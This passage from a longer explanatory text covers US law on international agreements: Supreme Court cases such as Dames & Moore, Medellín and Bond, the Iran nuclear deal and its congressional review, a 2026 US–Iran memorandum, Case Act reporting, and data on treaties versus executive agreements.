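Dames & Moore, an engineering firm, had sued Iran for about $3.4 million it was owed for studying possible sites for a nuclear power plant. It won court orders seizing Iranian property to secure its claim, and then a judgment. Ronald Reagan, who became president on the day the hostages left Iran, confirmed Carter's orders and suspended every claim that the new tribunal could hear. The firm sued the treasury secretary, arguing that no president acting alone could cancel its rights. The United States had to hand over Iranian assets by 19 July 1981, so the Supreme Court heard the case in late June and decided *Dames & Moore v. Regan* on 2 July.

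The Court treated the assets and the lawsuits separately. The 1977 statute let the president "nullify" rights in foreign property, and the firm had obtained its attachments under a permission that the Treasury could revoke. Carter therefore had Congress's approval when he cancelled the attachments.

No statute authorised the president to suspend lawsuits. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the Court, relied on how Congress had behaved. Presidents had long settled Americans' claims against foreign governments, and had made at least ten such agreements since 1952. Congress knew of the practice and had passed a law in 1949 to distribute the money from settlements, so Rehnquist inferred that it accepted the practice. He also gave weight to the fact that the tribunal offered the companies another way to collect.

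Rehnquist stressed that the decision was narrow and did not give presidents a general power to settle claims. Its reasoning still favors presidents, because it treats Congress's silence about a practice as approval. Congress can legally block a practice only by passing a statute, which the president can veto, so it may have stayed silent because it lacked the votes.

*Dames & Moore* built on two cases about the Soviet Union. When Franklin Roosevelt recognised the Soviet government in November 1933, that government agreed to transfer to the United States its claims to the American assets of Russian companies it had nationalised. In *United States v. Belmont* (1937), the Court let the federal government claim one company's deposit with a New York banker. It held that the agreement with the Soviet government had not needed the Senate's consent and that New York's policy could not block it. In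 *United States v. Pink* (1942), New York wanted to use a Russian insurer's remaining assets to pay the company's foreign creditors. The Court put the federal government's claim first, reasoning that the president's power to recognise a government includes the power to settle disputes that prevent recognition.

The Court went further in *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). Germany had agreed with Bill Clinton to set up a fund of 10 billion marks for victims of the Nazis, and Clinton had promised to discourage lawsuits and state measures against German companies. California required insurers to disclose the policies they had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. The agreement did not expressly override such a law, but the Court struck it down, five to four, because it interfered with the president's policy.

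All these cases concerned old claims for money, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Court declined to extend their reasoning to a different kind of obligation. Presidents also use sole executive agreements for many other purposes. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) lists recent agreements for which the State Department cited only the president's Article II powers. They include a security agreement with Ukraine, agreements on the legal status of American troops in Ecuador and Paraguay, and the agreement that founded the Board of Peace.

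The department cited the president's constitutional role as commander in chief for some of these agreements, and only the "conduct of foreign relations" for others. Article II does not contain that phrase. The Supreme Court has mentioned such a power in several opinions without defining it, so the legal basis for these agreements is much less certain than the basis for a settlement of claims.

### Why Obama chose a political commitment

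Iran reached the nuclear deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, but nobody signed it. In November 2015 the State Department told a member of Congress that the deal was "not a treaty or an executive agreement" and consisted of political commitments.

John Kerry, the secretary of state, gave the House Foreign Affairs Committee one reason that July: "you can't pass a treaty anymore". The Senate had rejected the disability convention less than three years earlier. Obama also needed no new legislation to carry out his side of the deal at first, because Congress had authorized presidents to waive most of the sanctions involved. And if Iran cheated, the United States could restore the sanctions at once without violating a legal obligation.

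A later president would have the same freedom. On 9 March 2015, during the talks, Tom Cotton of Arkansas and 46 other Republican senators told Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke "with the stroke of a pen" an agreement that Congress had not approved. Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, replied that a deal with six powers, endorsed by the United Nations Security Council, would not be for the United States alone to cancel.

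The Security Council endorsed the deal on 20 July 2015 and arranged to end its own sanctions. But its resolution only called on countries to support the deal. Most American lawyers did not read that as requiring the United States to keep its sanctions lifted, so the senators had described the president's legal freedom correctly.

### The review act and the filibuster

Congress also wanted a say before the sanctions came off. The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act passed the Senate by 98 votes to 1, with only Cotton against, and Obama signed it on 22 May 2015. It applies to any agreement with Iran about its nuclear programme, whether or not the agreement is binding. The Congressional Research Service's *Possible U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026) sets out how it works:

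1. Within five days of reaching an agreement, the president must send Congress the text and all related documents, with a report from the secretary of state on verification and a certification that the agreement meets American security goals.
2. Congress then has 30 days to review it, during which the president may not relieve Iran of any sanctions that Congress has imposed by statute. The period was 60 days for an agreement submitted in the summer of 2015.
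3. If Congress passes a joint resolution of disapproval and it becomes law, the president cannot waive those sanctions under the agreement, though the agreement itself remains in place.
4. If Congress does nothing, the president may use whatever waivers the sanctions laws allow.

A treaty's supporters need two-thirds of the Senate, or 67 votes if every senator is present, but the act put the burden on the deal's opponents. They needed 60 senators to end debate on a resolution of disapproval and, if Obama vetoed it, two-thirds of both houses to override him. He could therefore have saved the deal with 34 senators.

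Obama had the support of 42 senators. On 10 September 2015, all 54 Republicans and four Democrats voted to end debate on a resolution against the deal, two votes short of the 60 needed. Two later attempts also failed. In the House, a resolution to approve the deal lost by 162 votes to 269. The deal survived without Obama having to use his veto, although majorities in both houses had opposed it.

Congress later had an easier chance to end the 2015 agreement. The act required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying and that continued relief from sanctions was justified. In October 2017 Trump refused to do so, which gave Congress 60 days to restore the sanctions under a fast procedure that ruled out a filibuster. Republicans controlled both houses but did not use it.

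### What Iran had delivered by May 2018

The United States lifted its nuclear sanctions only after the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, confirmed on 16 January 2016 that Iran had taken the required first steps. Iran had cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,100, shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia, and filled the core of its Arak reactor with concrete. It could keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent, far below the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons.

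American officials estimated that Iran would now need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb, instead of two or three months. Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was within the main limits. They found only small exceptions, such as slightly too much heavy water twice in 2016.

Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States was leaving the deal. His main complaints were that some limits would expire after 10 or 15 years and that the deal did not cover missiles or Iran's support for armed groups. He restored the sanctions in August and November. The other governments stayed in the deal, but the sanctions also threatened foreign companies that traded with Iran, and most large European firms left.

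Iran stayed within the limits for another year and then began to exceed them step by step. It began enriching uranium to 60 per cent in April 2021. When Joe Biden tried to revive the deal, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave again, and his officials said they could not give one. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium at 60 per cent, enough for around ten weapons if it enriched the material further. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites that month.

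Making the 2015 nuclear deal a treaty might not have kept the United States in it, since Trump also left treaties that the Senate had approved. How much each country had already delivered seems to have mattered at least as much as legal form. In 1981 Iran freed the hostages within a day and could not take them back, and the claimants' money was in an account that Iran did not control. The nuclear deal depended on both governments continuing to comply for years. Trump could restore sanctions within months, and Iran could rebuild its uranium stockpile within a few years.

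### The 2026 memorandum

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Iran all but closed the Strait of Hormuz, the route for much of the world's oil, and the United States blockaded Iranian shipping. After a ceasefire in April and two months of talks, Trump signed an interim agreement on 17 June. The News International's *Text of interim US-Iran agreement sent to Congress* (2026) calls the agreement the Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding and reports that Pakistan signed as witness and mediator.

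The text has 14 points and is only 1,009 words long, according to Stuster (2026), in *Ceasefire Without End*. Some promises took effect at once:

- Both countries would end the war on all fronts, including Lebanon, and lift their blockades within 30 days. Iran promised free passage through the strait for 60 days.
- Iran would keep its nuclear programme as it was. The United States would impose no new sanctions and send no more forces to the region.
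- The United States would immediately waive sanctions on Iranian oil and give Iran access to its frozen funds, which Stuster puts at about $24 billion.

The two governments gave themselves 60 days to negotiate a final deal. Under that deal, the United States would end all sanctions, move forces away from Iran and help arrange a $300 billion reconstruction fund. They had already agreed that Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium under international supervision, but had not settled whether it could go on enriching. The memorandum did not mention Iran's missiles. The parties agreed to set up a body to monitor compliance, but the memorandum did not create one.

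The memorandum's legal status was unclear at first. Under its terms, Iran "shall not" obtain nuclear weapons and the United States "undertakes" to end sanctions. Governments normally use such language in binding agreements, which is why American negotiators at the 2015 Paris climate talks had insisted on removing a single "shall". But the State Department later reported the memorandum to Congress as a non-binding instrument, according to the Congressional Research Service, and cited only the president's powers under Article II.

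### Did Trump have to wait for Congress?

The 2015 review act has no expiry date. According to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers in the dark on Iran deal* (2026), Trump said on 16 June that he was willing to send the deal to Congress for review. The White House sent the text two days later. On 22 June, with at least 26 days of the review period left, the Treasury issued a licence suspending sanctions on Iranian oil.

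Law professors Duncan Hollis and Orde Kittrie, both former State Department lawyers, found no sign that the administration had sent Congress the verification report, the president's certification or any side agreements (*Why Hasn’t the Trump Administration Complied with the Law*, Small Wars Journal, 2026). Vice President JD Vance had spoken of "gentlemen's agreements", some of them oral. Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, had reportedly described a side letter inviting inspectors to Iran's nuclear sites.

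Vance said he was "quite confident" that the administration could lift the sanctions temporarily without asking Congress, the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) reported. He cited a Department of Justice opinion. The administration had not published the opinion by 1 July, so outside lawyers have had to guess at its reasoning.

Republican Senate leaders were moving towards the view that the memorandum was only an agreement to negotiate, according to Jewish Insider's *Some senators say Iran deal can skip Congress* (2026). The day before the White House sent the text to Congress, the Congressional Research Service had written that an "agreement to agree" might fall outside the act. But Iran's promise to leave its nuclear programme unchanged applied from the start, and the act's definition covers side documents and political commitments as well as formal agreements. The memorandum lacks nuclear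 promises that inspectors could verify, which helps the administration's case a little, but it would be strange if a president could avoid review by negotiating a weaker text.

Executive Functions' *The President is Legally Barred from Waiving Iranian Sanctions* considers three other arguments the administration might make. It suggests the best may be that Congress meant the act to apply only to the 2015 deal. Parts of the act do refer to that deal, but its main duties fall on "the President" and cover any agreement with Iran on the subject. The second argument is that the ban on sanctions relief begins only when a president chooses to submit an agreement to Congress, but the act also applies the ban during the period allowed for submission. The third is that the act interferes with the president's control of diplomacy. No Supreme Court decision, however, lets a president use a waiver power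 that Congress granted while ignoring the conditions Congress attached.

The act therefore probably applied, but it would be hard to enforce. The executive branch can act on its own reading of the law until Congress or a court stops it. Congress would need a veto-proof majority to disapprove the memorandum, and a court might find that nobody had the right to sue.

Compliance would have made the negotiations harder. A 30-day wait would have used up half the time set aside for reaching a final deal, and the United States had promised to issue the oil waivers "immediately".

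### How the memorandum broke down

The strait soon became the main dispute. The memorandum required only Iran's "best efforts" for safe passage, according to ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026). After Iran attacked commercial ships, the United States bombed Iran on two consecutive nights in early July. On 8 July, between the two rounds of strikes, Trump said the ceasefire deal was "over". That was 21 days after he signed it and ten days before the review period could have ended.

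The 60 days ran out in August without a final deal (The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran talks hit impasse as MoU's 60-day deadline expires*), although a Saudi channel said that the two governments had agreed to an extension. In September an Iranian official said that efforts to revive the memorandum were under way (Dunya News' *Iran says efforts underway for revival of Islamabad memorandum with US* (2026)). On 2 November Iran's foreign minister said that talks were taking place through mediators (CNA's *US signals progress in talks with Iran to avert renewed war* (2026)).

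By 3 December the United States was enforcing a blockade again and had turned back or redirected 163 commercial ships, while Iran claimed that tankers were hitting its mines in the strait (CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*). Iran still refers to American commitments under the memorandum, but neither government is keeping its main promises.

### What the Case Act requires

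The State Department reported the memorandum under the Case Act, which applies to agreements with every country. Congress passed the act in 1972 after discovering that the executive branch had made defence agreements without its knowledge. It required the secretary of state to send Congress every binding agreement that had not gone to the Senate as a treaty, within 60 days of its taking effect. Presidents could avoid this requirement by making non-binding agreements. *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice* (Hollis, 2026) calls the 2015 nuclear deal probably the most prominent example.

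Congress closed much of this gap in December 2022, with changes that took effect the following September. The State Department must now report each month on the agreements concluded the previous month and explain the legal authority for each. It must publish most of the texts within 120 days after they take effect. The law also covers "qualifying non-binding instruments". A political commitment qualifies if it could significantly affect American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either house's foreign affairs committee asks about it in writing. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used this power to ask for the terms on which El Salvador was detaining people removed from the United States, and the department produced them.

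Non-binding instruments that rest on the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies are exempt from reporting. Some scholars think this exemption may hide many commitments. An instrument is not exempt just because its subject is military, since the State Department has reported a multilateral understanding on military uses of artificial intelligence.

The law requires officials to write down the substance of a binding oral agreement, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the law has no similar rule for oral political commitments. That requirement may therefore not apply to Vance's oral "gentlemen's agreements" with Iran.

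### Late reports and a lawsuit

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published its first review of the new rules on 23 June 2026. GAO's *International Commitments* (2026) covers 311 agreements and instruments that the State Department reported between October 2023 and March 2025. The department reported nearly a third of them late. Congress learned of one agreement almost five months after it was concluded on 4 November 2024. The department also missed the publication deadline about half the time, and it spread the texts and legal explanations over four web pages that readers could not search together.

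Hollis puts the number of late reports at 90. Of the 311 items, 88 were non-binding, and the department reported those more promptly than the binding ones. Its explanations of legal authority were less useful, because for every non-binding instrument it gave the same general statement about the president's power to represent the country abroad. The department accepted five of GAO's seven recommendations.

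The publisher of Lawfare, an online journal of national security law, has sued the State Department for publishing texts late or not at all. On 31 August 2026 a federal trial court in Washington rejected most of the department's arguments for dismissing the case. The court held that the publisher could sue because it had allegedly been denied information the law requires the government to publish. Some other courts would also ask what harm the missing information caused, so the ruling could be reversed on appeal.

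Members of Congress who sued over treaties have usually failed to meet this requirement, including those who sued when George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Even if Lawfare's publisher wins, the court can only order the government to publish documents, not cancel the agreements they contain.

### Why reporting is not consent

Unlike the Treaty Clause, the Case Act requires no vote, and late reporting by the State Department does not make an agreement invalid. Members of Congress who object to an agreement can hold hearings, refuse funding or propose a bill, which the president can veto. In 1988–89 and again in 2005–07, Congress cut off funds for carrying out agreements that the department had reported late.

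Early reports are more useful for binding agreements that have not yet taken effect, because Congress still has time to legislate against them, but a political commitment can take effect on the day it is signed. The Case Act's monthly timetable gave the State Department until the end of July to report the Islamabad memorandum, about three weeks after Trump declared the ceasefire deal over.

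## Medellín and Bond: turning treaty promises into domestic law

When a president ratifies a treaty, the United States is bound to other governments to keep its promises, but many of those promises have no force in domestic law until Congress passes a statute to carry them out, known as implementing legislation. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a promise that Congress had passed no statute to carry out, and Texas executed a prisoner in breach of it. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), Congress had passed a statute banning chemical weapons, but its wording was so broad that prosecutors used it against a woman who had put an irritant on her rival's doorknob.

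### From a missed consular notice to an execution

On 29 June 1993, police in Houston arrested José Medellín, a Mexican citizen who had lived in the United States since early childhood, for the rape and murder of two teenage girls. He confessed within three hours. The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, which the United States ratified in 1969, requires the authorities to tell arrested foreigners that they may contact their consulate. Nobody told Medellín this, and a Texas court later sentenced him to death.

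Medellín did not complain about the missed notice until after his first appeal had failed. Texas judges ruled that he had complained too late and had not shown that the notice would have changed the result.

Mexico then sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, or World Court, which hears disputes between countries. The court had jurisdiction because both countries had ratified an Optional Protocol that let it decide disputes about the consular convention. On 31 March 2004, in *Avena*, it ruled that the United States had violated the rights of 51 Mexican prisoners, including Medellín. It required the United States to review their convictions and sentences "by means of its own choosing", even where state rules said that a prisoner had complained too late.

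President George W. Bush said in a memorandum of 28 February 2005 that the United States would comply "by having State courts give effect to the decision". A week later his administration gave notice that it was leaving the Optional Protocol, a move that would stop other countries from using the protocol to bring similar cases. Texas's highest criminal court refused to reopen Medellín's case because it held that neither the World Court's judgment nor the president's memorandum could override the state's limits on repeated challenges to a conviction. The Supreme Court agreed on 25 March 2008 by six votes to three.

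That July the World Court ordered the United States to delay the executions of Medellín and four other Mexicans, according to UN News' *UN voices serious concerns about US execution of Mexican national* (2008). The Texas parole board voted unanimously against clemency on 4 August, and Governor Rick Perry refused to grant a 30-day reprieve, as Amnesty International's *Further information UA 204/08* (2008) reported. The Supreme Court voted five to four against halting the execution, and Texas executed Medellín on the evening of 5 August.

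Everyone in the case accepted that the World Court's judgment bound the United States internationally, but whether the country complied depended on which state held the prisoner. Justice John Paul Stevens, who voted with the majority, urged Texas to hold the review anyway, because the burden on the state would be small. In 2004, Oklahoma's courts had ordered a hearing for Osbaldo Torres, another of the 51 prisoners, and its governor had reduced his death sentence to life in prison.

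### The test for self-execution

A treaty is self-executing if it becomes enforceable federal law as soon as the United States ratifies it. In *Medellín*, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that judges should look mainly at a treaty's text to decide whether the president and the Senate intended it to have that effect. If they did not, courts cannot enforce the treaty until Congress passes a statute to implement it.

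The duty to obey the World Court comes from Article 94 of the United Nations Charter, in which each member "undertakes to comply" with judgments in its own cases. Roberts read those words as a promise that governments would take action later, and he gave several other reasons for thinking that the judgment was not automatically American law:

- The Charter's only remedy for disobedience is an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. If American courts had to enforce the judgment at once, there would be nothing to veto.
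- Only countries can be parties to a case at the World Court, so the judgment was between Mexico and the United States.
- The executive branch had always said that these treaties did not create law that American courts could enforce.
- Nobody had found a country whose courts treated the World Court's judgments as automatically binding.

Two Supreme Court cases about one treaty show how much can depend on the wording. In 1819 Spain agreed to give Florida to the United States, and the treaty's English text said that earlier Spanish land grants "shall be ratified and confirmed". The Court ruled in 1829 that this was a promise of future legislation, so a landowner could not rely on it. Four years later, lawyers showed the Court the Spanish text, which confirmed the grants by force of the treaty itself, and the Court changed its mind.

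Self-execution does not settle everything. Courts generally presume that even a self-executing treaty does not give private people a right to sue.

### The dissent's objection

Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by two colleagues, started from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes treaties "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to them. He listed 29 cases in which the Supreme Court had held or assumed that a treaty provision was self-executing. He found only two in which it had held the opposite, including the 1829 ruling on Florida. Almost none of the treaties included language about self-execution.

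Breyer thought negotiators had good reasons not to say in a treaty whether courts could apply it directly. British courts cannot apply a treaty without an act of Parliament, while Dutch courts can apply many treaties directly, so a treaty among many countries can hardly set one rule for all of them. He would have asked instead whether a provision dealt with the ordinary work of judges, such as property or the rights of a defendant, and whether it set standards they could apply. Under that test, courts could enforce a promise to review criminal convictions but not a promise to make peace. He also warned that the United States had about 70 other treaties with similar clauses on the World Court.

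Roberts replied that senators could not know what they were voting for if judges decided afterwards, case by case, which treaties were law. He denied that a treaty had to contain any particular words. Yet he wrote that the executive branch could make a treaty self-executing by including language "plainly providing for domestic enforceability", which sounds like a demand for explicit wording.

Breyer gave the better account of the older cases, but the Court could have accepted it and reached the same result. Stevens agreed with him that there was no presumption against self-execution, and still thought that "undertakes to comply" most naturally meant a promise to take further steps. He contrasted that phrase with the much clearer language of the Law of the Sea Convention, which requires members to enforce the decisions of its seabed chamber as they would those of their own highest court.

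### What a president cannot do alone

Bush's lawyers argued that the treaties implicitly authorised him to carry out the judgment. Roberts answered that the Senate had approved the treaties on the understanding that they would not by themselves be domestic law. A president who made such a treaty domestic law on his own would be acting against that understanding, so Bush's action fell into the weakest of Justice Jackson's three categories of presidential power. The Congressional Research Service considers it unclear how far this reasoning applies beyond treaties of this kind.

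The administration also relied on *Dames & Moore* and other cases in which presidents had settled claims against foreign governments. Roberts distinguished those cases because presidents had settled such claims for two centuries with the knowledge of Congress, while no president had ever ordered state courts to reopen criminal convictions.

Earlier administrations had not claimed that power. In 1998 the World Court asked the United States to delay the execution of Angel Breard, a Paraguayan prisoner in Virginia. The secretary of state wrote to the governor to request a delay. The government's lawyers told the Supreme Court that federal officials could use "only persuasion", and Virginia executed Breard.

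A president can still comply with a treaty by using powers that Congress has already granted. After the World Court drew a maritime boundary between the United States and Canada in 1984, a federal agency issued a rule that followed it. In *Medellín*, by contrast, Bush had no statute allowing him to direct the Texas courts.

Congress could have passed a law to enforce the World Court's judgment. It has already made awards by certain investment tribunals enforceable as if an American state court had issued them. Stevens suggested that it could do the same for the World Court's judgments, with a waiting period in which the elected branches could object. Breyer doubted that Congress would agree to enforce every judgment in advance or find time to legislate for each one. A bill in 2011 would have let federal courts review the cases of foreign prisoners who had not been told of their right to contact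 their consulates. Congress had not passed it when Texas executed Humberto Leal, another of the 51 Mexicans covered by the judgment, that July.

### The Senate's declarations

The Senate can say whether a treaty is self-executing before a court has to decide. When it consented to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, it declared that the covenant's main articles "are not self-executing". It made similar declarations for treaties on torture and racial discrimination. Since *Medellín*, the Senate has regularly stated whether it considers a treaty self-executing, and it usually declares that tax and extradition treaties are.

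Critics object that the Supremacy Clause covers "all Treaties" and that the other parties never agreed to the Senate's declarations. American courts have followed the declarations anyway. That seems reasonable, since the Senate could have refused its consent and international law normally lets a country choose how to carry out its promises. The more serious problem arises when Congress does not then pass a statute. Congress has never passed a general statute to carry out the 1992 covenant, so people cannot use American courts to enforce covenant rights that go beyond existing American law.

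Senators can prevent such a gap by requiring Congress to pass implementing legislation before the president ratifies a treaty. In February 1986 they consented to the Genocide Convention on that condition. Congress made genocide a federal crime in November 1988, and Ronald Reagan's administration completed ratification later that month. The condition delayed American membership by more than two years.

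### Eighteen months without a chemical weapons law

The deadline for joining the Chemical Weapons Convention as an original member left no time for that approach. The United States met the deadline in April 1997 by ratifying without an implementing statute.

The Senate passed a bill to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention in May 1997. The House combined its own version with sanctions on foreign companies that helped Iran build missiles, and Clinton vetoed the combined bill in June 1998. Congress then put the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act near the end of a spending bill of more than 900 pages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States*. Clinton signed it on 21 October 1998.

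The Senate's consent had thus let the United States join on time, but for almost eighteen months the country lacked the law it needed to make private companies report their chemicals and admit inspectors, as the treaty required. The government declared its own weapons, but did not submit the companies' declarations, due in May 1997, until 2000, after officials had written detailed regulations.

### Warrants, trade secrets and refusals

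Much of the delay came from working out how foreign inspectors could enter private American plants. The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that even federal safety inspectors need a warrant if an employer refuses them entry.

The 1998 act wrote the Senate's two kinds of warrant into law. To get a warrant for a routine inspection, officials must show that the convention covers the plant and that inspectors chose it on neutral grounds, but they do not need evidence of wrongdoing.

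The criminal warrant for a challenge inspection requires probable cause, specific evidence that would lead a reasonable person to expect proof of a violation. That evidence may be secret intelligence that the accusing government does not want to give to an American judge. American officials must also get the warrant quickly, because the convention normally requires access to the site within 108 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country.

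The convention partly allows for this problem. A member must give inspectors as much access as it can, taking into account its constitutional rules on searches and property. If a judge refused a warrant, the United States could therefore argue that it had still complied, provided it offered another way to resolve the suspicion.

Companies also worried that inspectors would learn their trade secrets. The act exempts confidential business information from public requests for government records, and officials who wrongfully disclose it commit a crime. If an inspector leaks a secret, the company can seek compensation from the United States government, which can try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

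The rule that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds is the hardest of these to reconcile with the convention. During a challenge inspection, a member may cover equipment and protect sensitive areas, but it may not refuse the inspection. A president who used this power would be acting legally under American law but probably breaking the treaty.

### How a chemical weapons law reached a doorknob

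The convention also requires members to make its prohibitions part of their criminal law. The 1998 act made it a crime to use any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals, except for peaceful purposes. None of the Senate's conditions on the convention dealt with these penalties.

Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, repeatedly spread toxic chemicals on another woman's mailbox, car doors and front doorknob after discovering that her husband had made the woman pregnant. The woman's only injury was a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with possessing and using a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

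On 2 June 2014 all nine justices voted to overturn the conviction. Roberts, writing for six of them, reasoned that the states have the main responsibility for punishing local crime, so Congress had to make clear any intention to intrude so deeply on that role. He found no such intention in a law carrying out a treaty about chemical warfare and terrorism, and the convention did not require the United States to treat a household dispute as either.

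Justice Antonin Scalia objected that the statute plainly covered what Bond had done, and that the majority had rewritten it in a way that left nobody able to say exactly what it prohibited. He was right about the wording, because Bond's chemicals fit the definition and none of the exceptions applied. Roberts's reading fits the law's purpose better, but prosecutors must guess how serious a poisoning has to be for the statute to apply. Congress could have avoided the problem with a narrower definition.

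### *Missouri v. Holland* and its critics

The majority read the statute narrowly and so avoided deciding whether Congress had the power to pass it. The Constitution gives Congress a list of powers and leaves the rest to the states. *Missouri v. Holland* (1920) addressed whether a treaty can add to that list.

Congress had passed a law to protect migratory birds, and two lower federal courts had struck it down because they thought the subject belonged to the states. The United States then made a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, and Congress passed a new law to carry it out. Missouri sued. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes upheld the law, reasoning that if a treaty is valid, so is a statute that is necessary and proper to carry it out. He stressed that the birds crossed borders and that no state could protect them alone.

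Scalia and Justice Clarence Thomas would have rejected that rule. The Constitution lets Congress pass laws needed to carry out the power "to make Treaties". Scalia argued that this covers laws that help make treaties, such as those paying negotiators, but not laws that carry out what the treaties promise. For those, Congress would need to use another of the powers the Constitution lists. The law professor Nicholas Quinn Rosenkranz made a similar argument in 2005 and returned to it in *Bond v. United States*, an essay for the Cato Institute. He thinks there is little point in listing the powers of Congress if a treaty can enlarge them.

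A 1995 case shows what worries these critics. The Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because it had too little to do with commerce. Under Holmes's rule, the president and two-thirds of the Senate might allow Congress to pass such a ban by making a treaty on the subject with a single foreign government.

Thomas, joined by Scalia, also argued that treaties may deal only with relations between countries, not with purely domestic matters. Justice Samuel Alito did not join Scalia's argument against Holmes's rule, but he too thought that treaties must concern matters of legitimate international concern. He would have held that the convention exceeded the treaty power if it required the United States to punish conduct like Bond's.

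History also supports Holmes's defenders. After the Revolution, states obstructed the 1783 peace treaty with Britain by helping their citizens avoid old debts to British creditors, and the framers wrote the Supremacy Clause partly to stop this. If Scalia were right, the United States could make a valid treaty that only the states had the power to carry out. Limiting the subjects of treaties would address most of the critics' examples without that result, but judges would have to decide what counts as an international concern. The Court has adopted neither Scalia's view nor a subject limit, so *Missouri v. Holland* remains the law.

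### Why the commerce power usually suffices

Congress can regulate trade among the states and with foreign countries, and since the late 1930s the Supreme Court has read that power broadly. In 2005 the Court held that it covers even marijuana that patients grow at home for their own use, because such plants could affect the national market. Factories that make and sell chemicals fall much more clearly within that power.

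Opinio Juris' *Bond v. United States and the Non-Use of the Treaty Power* (2013) argues that Congress has hardly ever needed Holmes's rule, because its other powers already covered what it wanted to do. The question came up in *Bond* mainly because the government had dropped its commerce power argument earlier in the case. Warshawsky's *Federalism Constraints on the Treaty Power* (2024) reports that since 2000, the Supreme Court has cited *Missouri v. Holland* in only five majority opinions and one dissent, while more than 1,000 law review articles have cited it.

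The rule matters most for treaties on subjects with little connection to commerce, such as family law or the punishment of local crimes. An agreement that limits what companies make, sell or export would seldom depend on it.

### The ban on commandeering

Even when Congress has power over a subject, it cannot "commandeer" the states by ordering them to carry out a federal programme. The Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that Congress could not make state legislatures regulate radioactive waste, and in 1997 that it could not make local sheriffs check the backgrounds of gun buyers. Congress can override state laws, including existing ones on AI, but only by regulating people and companies itself.

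Federal officials must therefore carry out a treaty themselves unless the states volunteer. Under the 1998 act, for example, federal agencies collect the companies' declarations and escort the inspectors. Congress can also offer states money to help, as long as the terms are not coercive.

The Supremacy Clause requires state judges to apply valid federal law, which puts them in a different position from legislators and sheriffs. To carry out the *Avena* judgment, Congress could at least have passed a statute sending the prisoners' cases to federal courts, and Texas would have had to respect the outcome.

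The duty to tell arrested foreigners that they may have their consulates notified still falls mostly on local police, and the State Department sends them manuals and pocket cards that explain what to do. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a treaty can impose such a duty on state officers when an ordinary statute could not.

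## What large studies show about the choice of form and how long agreements last

The United States made almost 19,000 binding agreements between 1939 and 2016. Most caused no political fight like those over the Treaty of Versailles and the Iran nuclear deal, and many dealt with routine matters such as food aid, postal services and mapping. Scholars have built databases of these agreements to learn which form presidents choose and why, and whether treaties last longer than other agreements.

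### The shift away from treaties

*The Decline of Congress in the Conduct of Foreign Relations* (Goldsmith 2024) compared the number of treaties with the number of executive agreements, meaning all other binding agreements.

| Period | Treaties | Executive agreements | Treaties as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1789–1839 | 60 | 27 | 69% |
| 1839–1889 | 215 | 238 | 47% |
| 1889–1939 | 524 | 917 | 36% |
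| 1939–1989 | 702 | 11,698 | 5.7% |
| 1989–2016 | 388 | 6,172 | 5.9% |

Before 1989, treaties fell as a share of international agreements only because presidents were making so many more executive agreements. Presidents made more treaties between 1939 and 1989 than in any earlier half-century. The number of treaties began to drop around 2000. *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith, 2020) reports that Bill Clinton sent the Senate about 23 a year, George W. Bush about 12 and Barack Obama about five. Donald Trump sent five in his first three and a half years. Joe Biden sent three in his first two years (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023, *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*).

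The Senate approved an average of just over 15 treaties a year between 1930 and 1999, Just Security reported. The Senate approved none in the three years to August 2026. *An Empirical Look at US Treaty Practice* asks whether the Senate's unwillingness to consent explains part of the decline. Counts of submitted treaties cannot show whether it does, because a president who expects the Senate to reject a treaty may never submit it, as happened with the Kyoto Protocol.

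Executive agreements have become less common too. Clinton signed an average of 257 a year, Bush 230 and Obama 148. The State Department's public series, which leaves many out, contains 102 agreements for 2016 and 62 for 2022.

Bradley and colleagues found that American use of non-binding agreements had accelerated since 2005, and that many other countries had made a similar shift. They collected more than 3,000 of these agreements, partly through Freedom of Information Act requests to over twenty federal agencies. Some were joint statements by governments and the rest were more formal documents.

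Nobody can measure the growth exactly, because no office kept a central record and older documents are more likely to have been lost. The Defense Department alone identified more than 6,000 non-binding agreements in response to the scholars' lawsuit (Nixon 2026, *Congress Can't Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About*). In the GAO's 2026 audit, 28 per cent of the reported items were non-binding, not counting most defence and intelligence commitments.

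### How much permission Congress gave

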